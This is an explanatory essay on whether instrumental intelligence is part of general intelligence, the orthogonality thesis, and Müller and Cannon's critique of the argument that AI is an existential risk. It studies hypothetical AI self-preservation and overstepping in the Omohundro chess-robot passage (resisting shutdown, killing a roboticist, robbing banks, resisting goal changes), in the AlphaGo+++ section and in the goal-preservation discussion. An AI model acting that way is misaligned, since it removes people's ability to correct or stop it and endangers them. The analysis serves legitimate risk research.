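# Is instrumental intelligence part of general intelligence, and can systems with uneven abilities be ranked?

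## What do "instrumental" and "general" intelligence mean?

In 1997 the chess engine Deep Blue, a computer program that chooses moves in chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The best engines now beat every human player, but they are useless outside chess. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. An engine's ability may be a small amount of the intelligence a person has, one highly developed part of it without the rest, or something different that we also call "intelligence" out of habit.

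Philosophers of AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to given goals. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks and environments. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, hold that a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival needs both senses at once. Philosophers disagree about whether instrumental intelligence is simply a part of general intelligence, and about whether it makes sense to rank minds by intelligence when one mind is very good at one task and very bad at a similar one. Both disputes are needlessly hard to follow because "part", "subset" and "more intelligent" each have several meanings.

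### Instrumental intelligence and the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental notion its usual form in the literature on AI risk. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, whatever the ends are. One of his examples is an artificial mind whose only final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake) is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a mind is intelligent if it goes about the counting well, whether or not the counting is worth doing.

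Bostrom distinguishes instrumental intelligence from "rationality", which some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on another day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man might still plan flawlessly around his preference, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. He would then be highly intelligent in the instrumental sense, even if his preference were irrational.

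The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), defines intelligence in nearly the same way: an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. On this account, perceiving, learning and inventing matter because they help an entity act successfully. Russell applies the definition even to the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight lines for longer when it senses glucose increasing and tumbles more when it senses a decrease, so it tends to reach glucose. This gives it some intelligence, but very little, because it never learns. If every rising trail of glucose ended in poison, it would keep following the trails.

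Instrumental intelligence comes in degrees, and Russell's definition doesn't require it to be broad. A chess engine has a great deal of it within chess. Bostrom notes that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, so a single agent's instrumental ability can be uneven.

Bostrom uses this notion of intelligence to state the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The word "orthogonal" suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point represents an agent, and nearly all of these agents are possible. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He repeated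 the thesis in his 2014 book, and the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that "intelligence" there still means only efficiency at means-end reasoning, with no moral or evaluative content.

The thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom says it does not mean that it is easy in practice to give a superintelligent system the goal one would like it to have. *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper written in defence of the thesis, narrows it. The draft excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle, and it drops the suggestion that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. Because an agent can always be made less intelligent, the draft reduces the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

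This reduction also helps with the question of ranking. Bostrom's graph requires an axis on which every agent has a position, but Müller and Cannon, who describe the same picture, doubt that either intelligence or goals vary along just one dimension. The reduced version requires only a rough idea of what "highly intelligent" means.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

General intelligence requires breadth. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan, so that they can meet complex information-processing challenges across many natural and abstract domains. It contrasts them with narrow systems, which are competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, however well they perform them. The book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly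 exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Bostrom illustrates the contrast mainly with chess. A special-purpose algorithm running on fast processors was enough to produce a machine that played very strong chess and did nothing else. People had once supposed that a machine would need a good deal of general intelligence to reach grandmaster level, because the game seemed to call for abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking.

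The best-known definition of intelligence in the field fits both instrumental and general intelligence. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than seventy definitions into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed as a mathematical formula. Müller and Cannon cite this sentence as an account of instrumental intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence in almost the same words, and list Legg and Hutter's definition as related to their own. The sentence supports both readings because "achieve goals" is the instrumental idea and "a wide range of environments" is the general one. *General purpose intelligence* also combines the two ideas. The draft treats "intelligence" as a synonym for efficiency or instrumental rationality, and then makes the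 test whether an agent can achieve its goals in varied and general situations.

General intelligence may have features that instrumental intelligence lacks. Breadth is one candidate, and Müller and Cannon add another, the ability to reflect on one's own final goals and possibly revise them. The logic of "part" and "subset" is the same whichever candidate one accepts.

### Three meanings of "subset"

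Müller and Cannon call it plausible to treat general intelligence as a superset of instrumental intelligence. How the two notions relate depends on what one takes the members of these sets to be.

Instrumental and general intelligence could be abilities. On this component reading, general intelligence has several requirements, and skill at finding means is one of them, perhaps alongside others such as breadth or goal reflection. Müller and Cannon evidently have this reading in mind, because they later refer to the instrumental "part" of general intelligence.

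One interpretation, which can be called the class reading, compares two classes: all agents with instrumental intelligence and all agents with general intelligence. The question is then which class lies inside the other.

If general intelligence includes instrumental ability as a component, then every generally intelligent agent has instrumental ability, so generally intelligent agents are a subset of instrumentally intelligent ones. The larger class also includes the chess engine and Russell's bacterium, which are not generally intelligent. Similarly, javelin throwing is a component of the decathlon, so all decathletes can throw a javelin, but many javelin throwers are not decathletes. "General intelligence is a superset of instrumental intelligence" is therefore true on the component reading, which compares abilities, but false on the class reading, which compares agents.

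Instrumental ability comes in degrees, so the larger class needs a threshold, and the reversal holds only if general intelligence requires at least that much instrumental ability. The component must also be instrumental ability as such, not skill at a particular task. For example, many generally intelligent people have never learned chess, so the generally intelligent are not a subset of chess players.

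All generally intelligent agents are instrumentally intelligent, but the orthogonality thesis could hold for instrumentally intelligent agents without holding for generally intelligent ones. The thesis says that for nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal, some possible agent has that pairing. A claim about every instrumentally intelligent agent would cover the generally intelligent ones, but a claim that some such agent is possible need not. Similarly, all decathletes throw the javelin, but the fact that some javelin throwers cannot run a mile does not imply that some decathletes cannot. Even if an agent that counts sand for its own sake is possible, it takes a separate argument to show that such an agent could also be generally intelligent.

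The third meaning is about whether one particular system, such as a person, can do everything that another, such as the engine, can do. A system's capability profile lists its score on each task. Its competence can then be represented as a set of pairs, each consisting of a task and a level at which the system can perform it. A chess player of master strength can also play at beginner strength, so a master's set includes the lower levels of chess as well as the top one. On this profile reading, one system is a subset of another if every pair in its set is also in the other's.

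### Dominance and the two kinds of order

The profile reading is equivalent to a familiar relation called dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table below gives invented scores from 0 to 10 on two tasks, where 0 means the system cannot do the task at all.

| System | Chess | Finding the way across a city |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 3 |
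| Adult | 4 | 8 |
| Chess engine | 10 | 0 |
| Machine as good as the adult at each task | 10 | 8 |

The adult dominates the child. Written as pairs, the child's competence consists of chess at level 1 and wayfinding at levels 1 to 3, and the adult's set contains all four pairs. In general, if one system scores at least as high as another on every task, it reaches every level the other reaches, so its set contains the other's set. Conversely, if one system's set contains another's, it includes the other's top level on each task, so the first system scores at least as high on every task. Inclusion on the profile reading is therefore the same relation as "at least as good on every task". If the two profiles also differ, the system with the larger set is better on some task and so dominates the other.

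The engine's set has ten pairs, chess at levels 1 to 10. The adult's set contains the first four of these but not the other six, so the engine's competence is not a subset of the adult's, even though the adult also plays chess. Only the engine's list of tasks, without the levels, is a subset of the adult's. Anyone who pictures a narrow system as a small region within human intelligence is probably picturing that list and leaving out how well each party performs. The adult's competence is not a subset of the engine's either, since the engine cannot cross a city, so neither dominates the other.

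A relation that leaves some pairs unranked in this way is a partial order. A total order ranks every pair, as height does for people, since one of any two people is at least as tall as the other. Being unranked is different from being tied. If two people are the same height, an extra millimetre makes one of them taller, but raising the engine's chess score further would still leave it unranked against the adult.

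Describing AI systems as climbing from "below human" to "above human" assumes a total order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject that assumption, note that an exponential curve of rising intelligence makes no sense without a linear ordering on its vertical axis. The suggestion that an engine has a small amount of what people have also requires a single scale that includes both. Dominance does not supply such a scale. Constructing one requires an aggregation rule, which turns a whole profile of abilities into a single number.

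Dominance also depends on how finely one divides up the tasks. Bostrom reports that in 2012 the crossword program Dr. Fill scored in the top quartile at a tournament against human contestants. It perfectly completed the puzzle that people rated hardest, but it was stumped by a couple of odd puzzles that required spelling backwards or writing answers diagonally. The program outranks most of the field if crosswords count as one task, but if ordinary and odd crosswords count as separate tasks, it no longer outranks a lower-scoring contestant who could handle the backward spelling.

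The last row of the table applies dominance to the term "human-level". The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that if a human-level machine must be at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first such machine will in practice be much better at many of them and may seem far above human level. A machine could instead be called human-level if it is competitive with a human overall, with some superhuman talents and some gaps, but the group thinks this version is hard to define meaningfully.

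Even superintelligence does not require dominance. Bostrom defines it as performance far beyond the human in *virtually* all domains of interest, and *General purpose intelligence* defines a superhuman AI as one that beats the best human in all, "or almost all", tasks. A machine that far outperformed people at every task but one would meet both definitions, yet dominance would leave it unranked against a person who was better at that one. Most people would still call the machine more intelligent, so they must be using some other rule to compare the two.

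## Why would general intelligence contain more than instrumental intelligence?

Müller and Cannon make the main case that general intelligence has an ingredient that instrumental intelligence lacks. They reached this view while examining what they call the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, which they reconstruct as follows:

- Premise 1, the singularity claim: AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
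- Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, in a short form: an agent can have any goals, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: such an AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity.

The singularity claim develops an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The argument also depends on the orthogonality thesis, because a superintelligence bound to have good goals would not be a threat.

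One of the two authors opened an online discussion of the paper under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" means existential risk). There the authors gave a tighter version of the argument: humanity faces an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals. They doubt that one system can meet both conditions. One participant objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control, and the authors accepted that the argument may not need the stronger claim.

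### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through can fail even when all its premises are true. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it does not follow that no feather is dark.

In the singularity claim, they argue, the word means general intelligence, since writers describe superintelligence as much more of what humans have. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, which Müller and Cannon trace to decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. According to that theory, a rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

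EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values it. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and searches through more actions, but it takes U as given. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward its designer specifies, cannot revise that reward. Müller and Cannon also cite O. B. Vassend, who observed that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while keeping its probabilities fixed. Decision theorists have mostly neglected that possibility, so goal reflection is missing from the standard theory but compatible with it.

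When the two senses are made explicit, the first premise is about *generally* superintelligent AI and the second is about any level of *instrumental* intelligence. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument is invalid. They do not conclude that AI is safe, and they say they may have overlooked a sound argument.

### Does the thesis carry over from the part to the whole?

One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence must also be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold only for "a part of general intelligence, the instrumental part". They say little more, but we can test their claim by describing each agent with three coordinates: its instrumental level, its reflective level (how well it can assess and revise its own final goals) and its final goal. As they understand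 it, a generally intelligent agent has high instrumental and reflective levels.

The table below describes an invented world with two levels of each ability and two goals.

| Instrumental level | Reflective level | Final goal: count sand | Final goal: relieve suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Possible | Possible |
| High | Low | Possible | Possible |
| Low | High | Impossible | Possible |
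| High | High | Impossible | Possible |

In this world, any instrumental level can go with any goal, since at least one row allows each combination. But the agents that count sand are all low in reflection, and the generally intelligent agents in the last row never count sand. So the orthogonality thesis holds here for instrumental intelligence but not for general intelligence.

The instrumental thesis is that for every instrumental level and nearly every goal, an agent with that level and goal is possible at *some* reflective level. The thesis about general intelligence requires such an agent to be possible at *every* reflective level, including the highest, which does not follow from the instrumental thesis. Müller and Cannon's remark therefore passes the test. However, a table with "possible" in every cell would also fit the instrumental thesis, so the remark does not settle whether the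 thesis is false of generally intelligent agents.

In one of his defences of the thesis, Bostrom considers the possibility that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them is motivated to act on them. He replies that the thesis could still be true if an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty needed to understand those facts. Such an agent belongs in the second row of the table. The reply defends the thesis as he states it, but it does not cover agents that have that faculty.

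There may be no systems that fit the second row. If extremely good planning required a high reflective level, no highly capable planner could count sand for its own sake, and the thesis would fail even for instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon raise a similar worry, since a superintelligent planner would seem to need to understand agents, intentions and ethical reflection on goals, but they grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. That seems reasonable, because a planner could understand how people reflect on their goals without questioning its own.

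### Orthogonality as a claim about general intelligence

To extend the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence, its defenders need to add that, for nearly any final goal, there could be a highly capable agent that assessed the goal as well as any agent can and still kept it. This premise would change "impossible" to "possible" in the last row. Müller and Cannon's first attempt to repair the argument reads the thesis as a claim about general intelligence, so it needs this premise, which they find implausible.

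Müller and Cannon base their argument on human beings, who reflect on their goals, often because two of them conflict, and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Even a person raised to count grains of sand could come to doubt that the counting was worthwhile. Müller and Cannon argue that an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance should be able to do the same. They consider four objections: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but never do it, might reflect but never revise their goals, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

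The human example shows that general intelligence *allows* an agent to change its goals. But refuting the claim that a generally intelligent agent could keep a goal such as counting sand requires showing that *every* such agent would give it up. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* calls this stronger view "inevitablist". On this view, even if designers tried to build a machine that only wanted paperclips, it would reflect on the goal and reject it as stupid. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that people pursue very different goals for years, such as proving Fermat's last theorem or reaching nirvana. Another noted that reflection rules out strange goals only if it leads all agents in the same direction. One of the paper's authors acknowledged there that they assume the results of reflection are "not random". The argument depends heavily on this assumption, and the paper supports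 it with little beyond the human case.

The usual argument for the further premise is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goals it already has. *Reflective degree of freedom* uses the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, which he does not want. A machine that wants paperclips would refuse to stop wanting them for the same reason, so both goals are stable under reflection. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise argues that a superintelligence able to reconsider its goals would usually have no instrumental reason to change them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suggests an intermediate possibility in which reflection might lead to several possible goals, but far fewer than nearly all.

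Bostrom calls this tendency to keep one's final goals "goal-content integrity", and he lists exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others can trust its promises, or because others have preferences about its goals. It might already want to become an agent with different values, such as compassion. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and will almost never matter.

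*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that instrumental rationality gives an agent a reason to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Abandoning a goal does not violate this requirement, because the agent then no longer has that goal. If the objection is right, an instrumentally rational agent may drop its goals without error. But it may also keep them, and the further premise requires only that it can.

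In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, the final version of the draft *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues for orthogonality by describing how one could build superintelligent systems with different goals. Suppose someone could build an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with some goal G could then ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together the two would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Armstrong concludes that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must also hold that nobody could build an oracle. This is good evidence that great instrumental ability can go with nearly any goal. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because neither AI needs to consider whether G is worth pursuing.

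Two recent papers reject the terms of this dispute in opposite ways. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that intelligence and values are separate, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for evolved organisms, but it doesn't show that nobody could design an intelligent machine with a strange goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates the two more sharply, using "intelligence" only for pursuing a goal that one accepts and "wisdom" for questioning the goal. This protects the orthogonality thesis by moving reflection outside intelligence, but it only renames the table's second column and does not settle whether an agent with both intelligence and wisdom could have counting sand as its goal.

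Müller and Cannon discuss two assumptions that might save the standard argument. The first is relativism about goals. If any goal is as good as any other, reflection can't show that one is better, and orthogonality holds for general intelligence too. They object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. The second is that a machine might realise it should pursue different goals but have no motivation to do so. The argument would then no longer depend on the orthogonality thesis, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have moral insight without being motivated by it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, and Hume denied it.

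Even if the further premise is true, it shows only that dangerous agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes discussions of AI risk for moving from this theoretical possibility to a stronger claim, and so exaggerating the chance of hostile AI. Estimating that chance requires evidence about which goals developers are likely to give their systems and whether the systems would keep them.

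### Frames and the singularity claim

Müller and Cannon's second attempt to repair the argument uses the instrumental sense of intelligence in both premises. The singularity claim then becomes that an AI with superhuman skill at finding means, and nothing else, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept that such systems can exist. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already superintelligent at the board games they play, yet they threaten nobody. A chess program knows nothing about the rest of the world, or even what chess pieces look like. Müller and Cannon ask how such a system could begin to consider anything else.

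They describe the difficulty in terms of frames. A frame is the set of considerations an agent treats as relevant to a problem. The term comes from the "frame problem", an old puzzle in AI about how to specify what is relevant. A chess program's frame contains the board and the legal moves, but a person can step outside that frame. An adult playing a young child, for instance, might decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

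The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that values only winning as many chess games as possible against good players. It cannot win games if a roboticist unplugs it, so it tries to prevent that, if necessary by killing the roboticist. It also wants computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it breaks into computers and robs banks. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

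Müller and Cannon retell the story with a chess computer that improves itself for a long time and then steps outside the frame of chess moves. They argue that this step takes more than instrumental intelligence. Omohundro's own version has no such step, because he assumes from the start that the robot is a rational agent that compares possible futures of the world, including futures in which someone has unplugged it. His example shows what an agent with a wide frame might do to pursue a narrow goal, but it does not explain how a system with a narrow frame could acquire a wide one.

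Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem of how to fight and stay alive stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. She may even decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to be more like the general. Russell, for example, argues that a robot would protect itself without anyone programming it to, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". A robot that can work this out is already considering more than how to fetch the coffee.

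An AI that cannot widen its frame is therefore not an existential risk, while one that can seems to have general intelligence. Müller and Cannon see no reason why the second kind of AI should be able to consider everything relevant except whether its goals are worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous system needs a wide frame. But their example of the general does not show that a wide frame leads to reflection on final goals, because she changes her mind about which battles to fight but still wants to win the war. Bostrom makes the same distinction. He says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new, and he applies his argument for goal preservation only to final goals. A general who concluded that the war was unjust and resigned would be a better example for Müller and Cannon, though even she might be acting on a deeper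 goal that she had always had. A participant in the online discussion objected that the paper shows people changing only their intermediate goals. One of the paper's authors replied that they have no theory of goals, and left open whether an agent needs some immovable goal in order to judge anything at all.

### The thoughts of AlphaGo+++

To show why it seems arbitrary to stop short of goal reflection, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. They list fourteen thoughts and sort them by whether, according to the standard argument, the system could have them. The table paraphrases eight of the thoughts.

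| Accessible to the system | Not accessible to the system |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing the human, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I cannot win if I am turned off. | World domination may involve suffering and violate rights. |
| Dominating the world improves my chances. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
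| I should kill all humans, because that would help me win. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |

It would be arbitrary to say that the system could never have some of the thoughts on the right. The thought that world domination may cause suffering is largely a prediction about people, and a system planning to dominate the world would need to be good at such predictions. But a defender of orthogonality can accept that the system could have this thought. As one participant in the discussion put it, an agent that wanted only to win at Go could answer questions about suffering correctly and still not care about it.

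Much of the disagreement comes from the word "accessible", which can mean either that the system can consider a thought or that the thought can change what the system does. One author wrote in the discussion that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent *cannot consider* whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. Bostrom's thesis does not imply this, because it limits only what one can infer about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, not what the agent can think about. The last thought on the right is a harder case. If AlphaGo+++ came to *believe* that some things were more important than winning at Go, whether it would still aim only to win depends on the disputed link between moral insight and motivation.

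### A continuum between the two notions

Müller and Cannon concede that there may be a continuum of notions of intelligence, from the strictly instrumental, through notions that allow some widening of frames, to unlimited consideration of goals. They add that there may be technical ways to design a system that falls in the middle, but they do not pursue the idea. In the online discussion, one of them wrote that a system seems to need a fairly high degree of generality to be an existential risk, and that this degree would exclude orthogonality.

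That claim involves two thresholds: the generality at which a system could escape human control, and the generality at which reflection would start to restrict its final goals. Suppose generality runs from 0 to 10, with the first threshold at 6 and the second at 8. A system at 7 could then escape control with nearly any final goal, and the standard argument would hold for it. Müller and Cannon need reflection to restrict goals by the time systems become dangerous, but they do not show that it would.

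Placing both abilities on one continuum also assumes that they increase together. The example of the general suggests that widening one's frame and questioning one's final goals are separate abilities. If so, a system could become very good at taking the whole world into account when planning and still never ask whether its final goal was worth achieving.

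## Could all intelligence be instrumental?

Müller and Cannon's objection to the risk argument works only if some ability belongs to general intelligence but not to instrumental intelligence. The mathematician Häggström doubts that any such ability exists. He says he would struggle to name an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he thinks it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone gives a clear counterexample. If he is right, "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises of the risk argument, and general intelligence differs from instrumental intelligence only in breadth.

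A participant in the online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper gave an argument that supports him. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have a reason to write a good philosophy essay if doing so led to more paperclips. The same goes for any task that someone can grade, including predicting what an ethical person would do. Skill at moral reasoning can therefore serve a goal that has nothing to do with morality.

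The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, explains how instrumental skill can be general. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, every problem-solving method does equally well on average across all conceivable tasks. For example, a program that does sums correctly scores well on tests that reward right answers and badly on tests that penalise them. But people need right answers far more often than wrong ones, and most real goals share subtasks, such as recognising objects or acquiring resources. On this account, general intelligence is skill at these shared subtasks.

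One reader objected that factoring large numbers and winning at Go share no subtasks, yet a method that favours simple hypotheses would do better at both than one that doesn't. tailcalled replied that people use quite different algorithms for the two, and that computing power helps with both. Neither explanation of general competence involves assessing one's own goals.

Häggström's claim is easy to satisfy, however, because almost any ability serves some goal. The ability to question one's goals helps a person who wants to live well, so it counts as instrumental by this test, even though a chess engine lacks it. The claim removes the boundary between the two kinds of intelligence, but we can't infer from it whether a very capable agent would question its final goal or what would happen if it did.

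How people define intelligence may also affect what they build. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the instrumental view for encouraging developers to make agents that optimise their designers' goals and cannot question them. It proposes machines that can dissent about final goals and help people work out which goals are worth pursuing. This argument supports building AI systems that can reflect on their goals, but it doesn't show that every capable system will be able to.

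### Would a superintelligent agent revise its goals?

Müller and Cannon considered four ways an intelligent agent might keep a bizarre goal. Häggström rejects two of them: that the agent could not reflect on its goals, and that it would revise them but not act on the new ones. An agent that could not reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have, so it would not be superintelligent as Bostrom defines the term. Häggström also takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve, so on his view it cannot revise its goals without acting on the new ones.

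It is less clear whether a superintelligent agent *would* reflect. It would often think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is part of planning, but Häggström is unsure how often it would think about its final goal. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and says that the answer may depend on the AI's design. An agent might also reflect too late. One participant in the online discussion imagined an agent that was too busy to think about ethics until 30 million years after it had destroyed all life, and only then concluded that Go doesn't matter.

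Häggström's main argument is about revision. Like Gandhi with the pill, an AI that wants only paperclips judges a new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by the goal it already has. If U is the number of paperclips, the AI will switch only if

E[U | switch] > E[U | keep],

where each side is the number of paperclips it expects after that choice. An agent that cares about ecosystems will usually make fewer paperclips, so the AI usually keeps its goal.

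There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips. The threat works under both classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. Häggström thinks it fails under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory motivated partly by the hope of making agents immune to such blackmail.

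Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that in *any* environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The weak version says that more or less any such combination is possible in *some* environment. The kidnapping is a problem only for the strong version, because the maximiser could have kept its goal if nobody had kidnapped it.

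The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that a machine that reached that conclusion would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". This makes his position very hard to refute, because one can redescribe any agent that revises its final goal as having had a more complicated goal all along. Häggström later admitted that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

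His mechanism also depends on how the agent values the future. A critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* describes an agent that maximises

E[Σ<sub>t</sub> V<sub>t0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)].

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time *t*, and V<sub>t0</sub> measures how much the agent values that state by its current standards. An agent that judges future states this way has a reason to protect its present values. An agent that judged each future state by the values it would hold then would have a reason to adopt values that were easy to satisfy. Both could be excellent planners, so goal preservation does not follow from intelligence alone. The critic expects developers to build agents that protect their values, because humans roughly do this, current AIs seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

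Another assumption is that the agent has a definite final goal. In the online discussion, a participant compared an AI with a programmed utility function to a traveller with a map and a route finder. The function assigns a number to every direction, so the AI never has to work out where it should go. Another participant replied that this applies only to systems that contain a utility function, and that people often confuse these with systems whose behaviour can merely be *described* as maximising something.

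People probably do not contain such a function. Häggström suggests that they change their goals because they have no clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. He sees this flexibility as a sign of confusion, not of greater intelligence. For him, the closest human equivalent of the paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Calling people confused seems too harsh on those who have thought carefully about how to live. His explanation may also limit his argument, because an AI with goals as unclear and conflicting as a person's might change them in similar ways.

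Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, a current training method in which developers reward a system for certain results and it learns to obtain more reward. Developers can train systems to excel at obtaining nearly any kind of reward, even a pointless one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung infers that, if the reward determines the goal, skill and goals are largely independent in such systems.

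He leaves open whether developers could produce broad competence in the real world with just as wide a range of rewards. If only some rewards work, broad competence would restrict final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, this would support Müller and Cannon better than the fact that people reflect on their goals does. But as Dung notes, it would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely, not impossible.

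### Considering a thought and being moved by it

Müller and Cannon complain that their imaginary AlphaGo+++ could have thoughts about bribery and murder but not about the value of keeping promises. Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible in two senses. It is *weakly* accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Any thought that people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, including the thought that killing all humans is bad.

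Strong accessibility is different because greater intelligence can reduce it. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because it is false. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false if "utility" means what it means to an agent that cares only about winning at Go. If the number of wins stays the same, the killing has zero utility.

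This depends on reading "utility" and "better" in terms of the agent's own goal. A system that understood English would know that people don't use the words that way, so Häggström also considers versions in which their meaning is fixed. AlphaGo+++ could discover that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments or reduce total pleasure minus suffering. He expects it to accept such claims and carry on, because its goal is about Go rather than the Commandments or the total.

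Several participants in the online discussion made the same point. One, a moral realist (someone who thinks there are objective facts about right and wrong), still defended orthogonality, arguing that it concerns combinations of intelligence and *goals*, not intelligence and ethical beliefs. An AI could know that making paperclips was wrong and make them anyway. One reply to the authors was that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it.

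To help readers imagine being unmoved, another participant described a situation in which you learn for certain that everyone else is in a secret prison and that you are in a simulation whose other inhabitants are not conscious. If White wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, and if Black wins, everyone is tortured for ever. You would bribe the simulated opponent without hesitation, and the thought that winning by superior play is more honourable would not move you. The story shows that a sane planner could have the thoughts that Müller and Cannon find sinister and dismiss the others. But it does not show that anyone could go on caring about Go for its own sake, because in the story you care about the game only for the sake of the prisoners.

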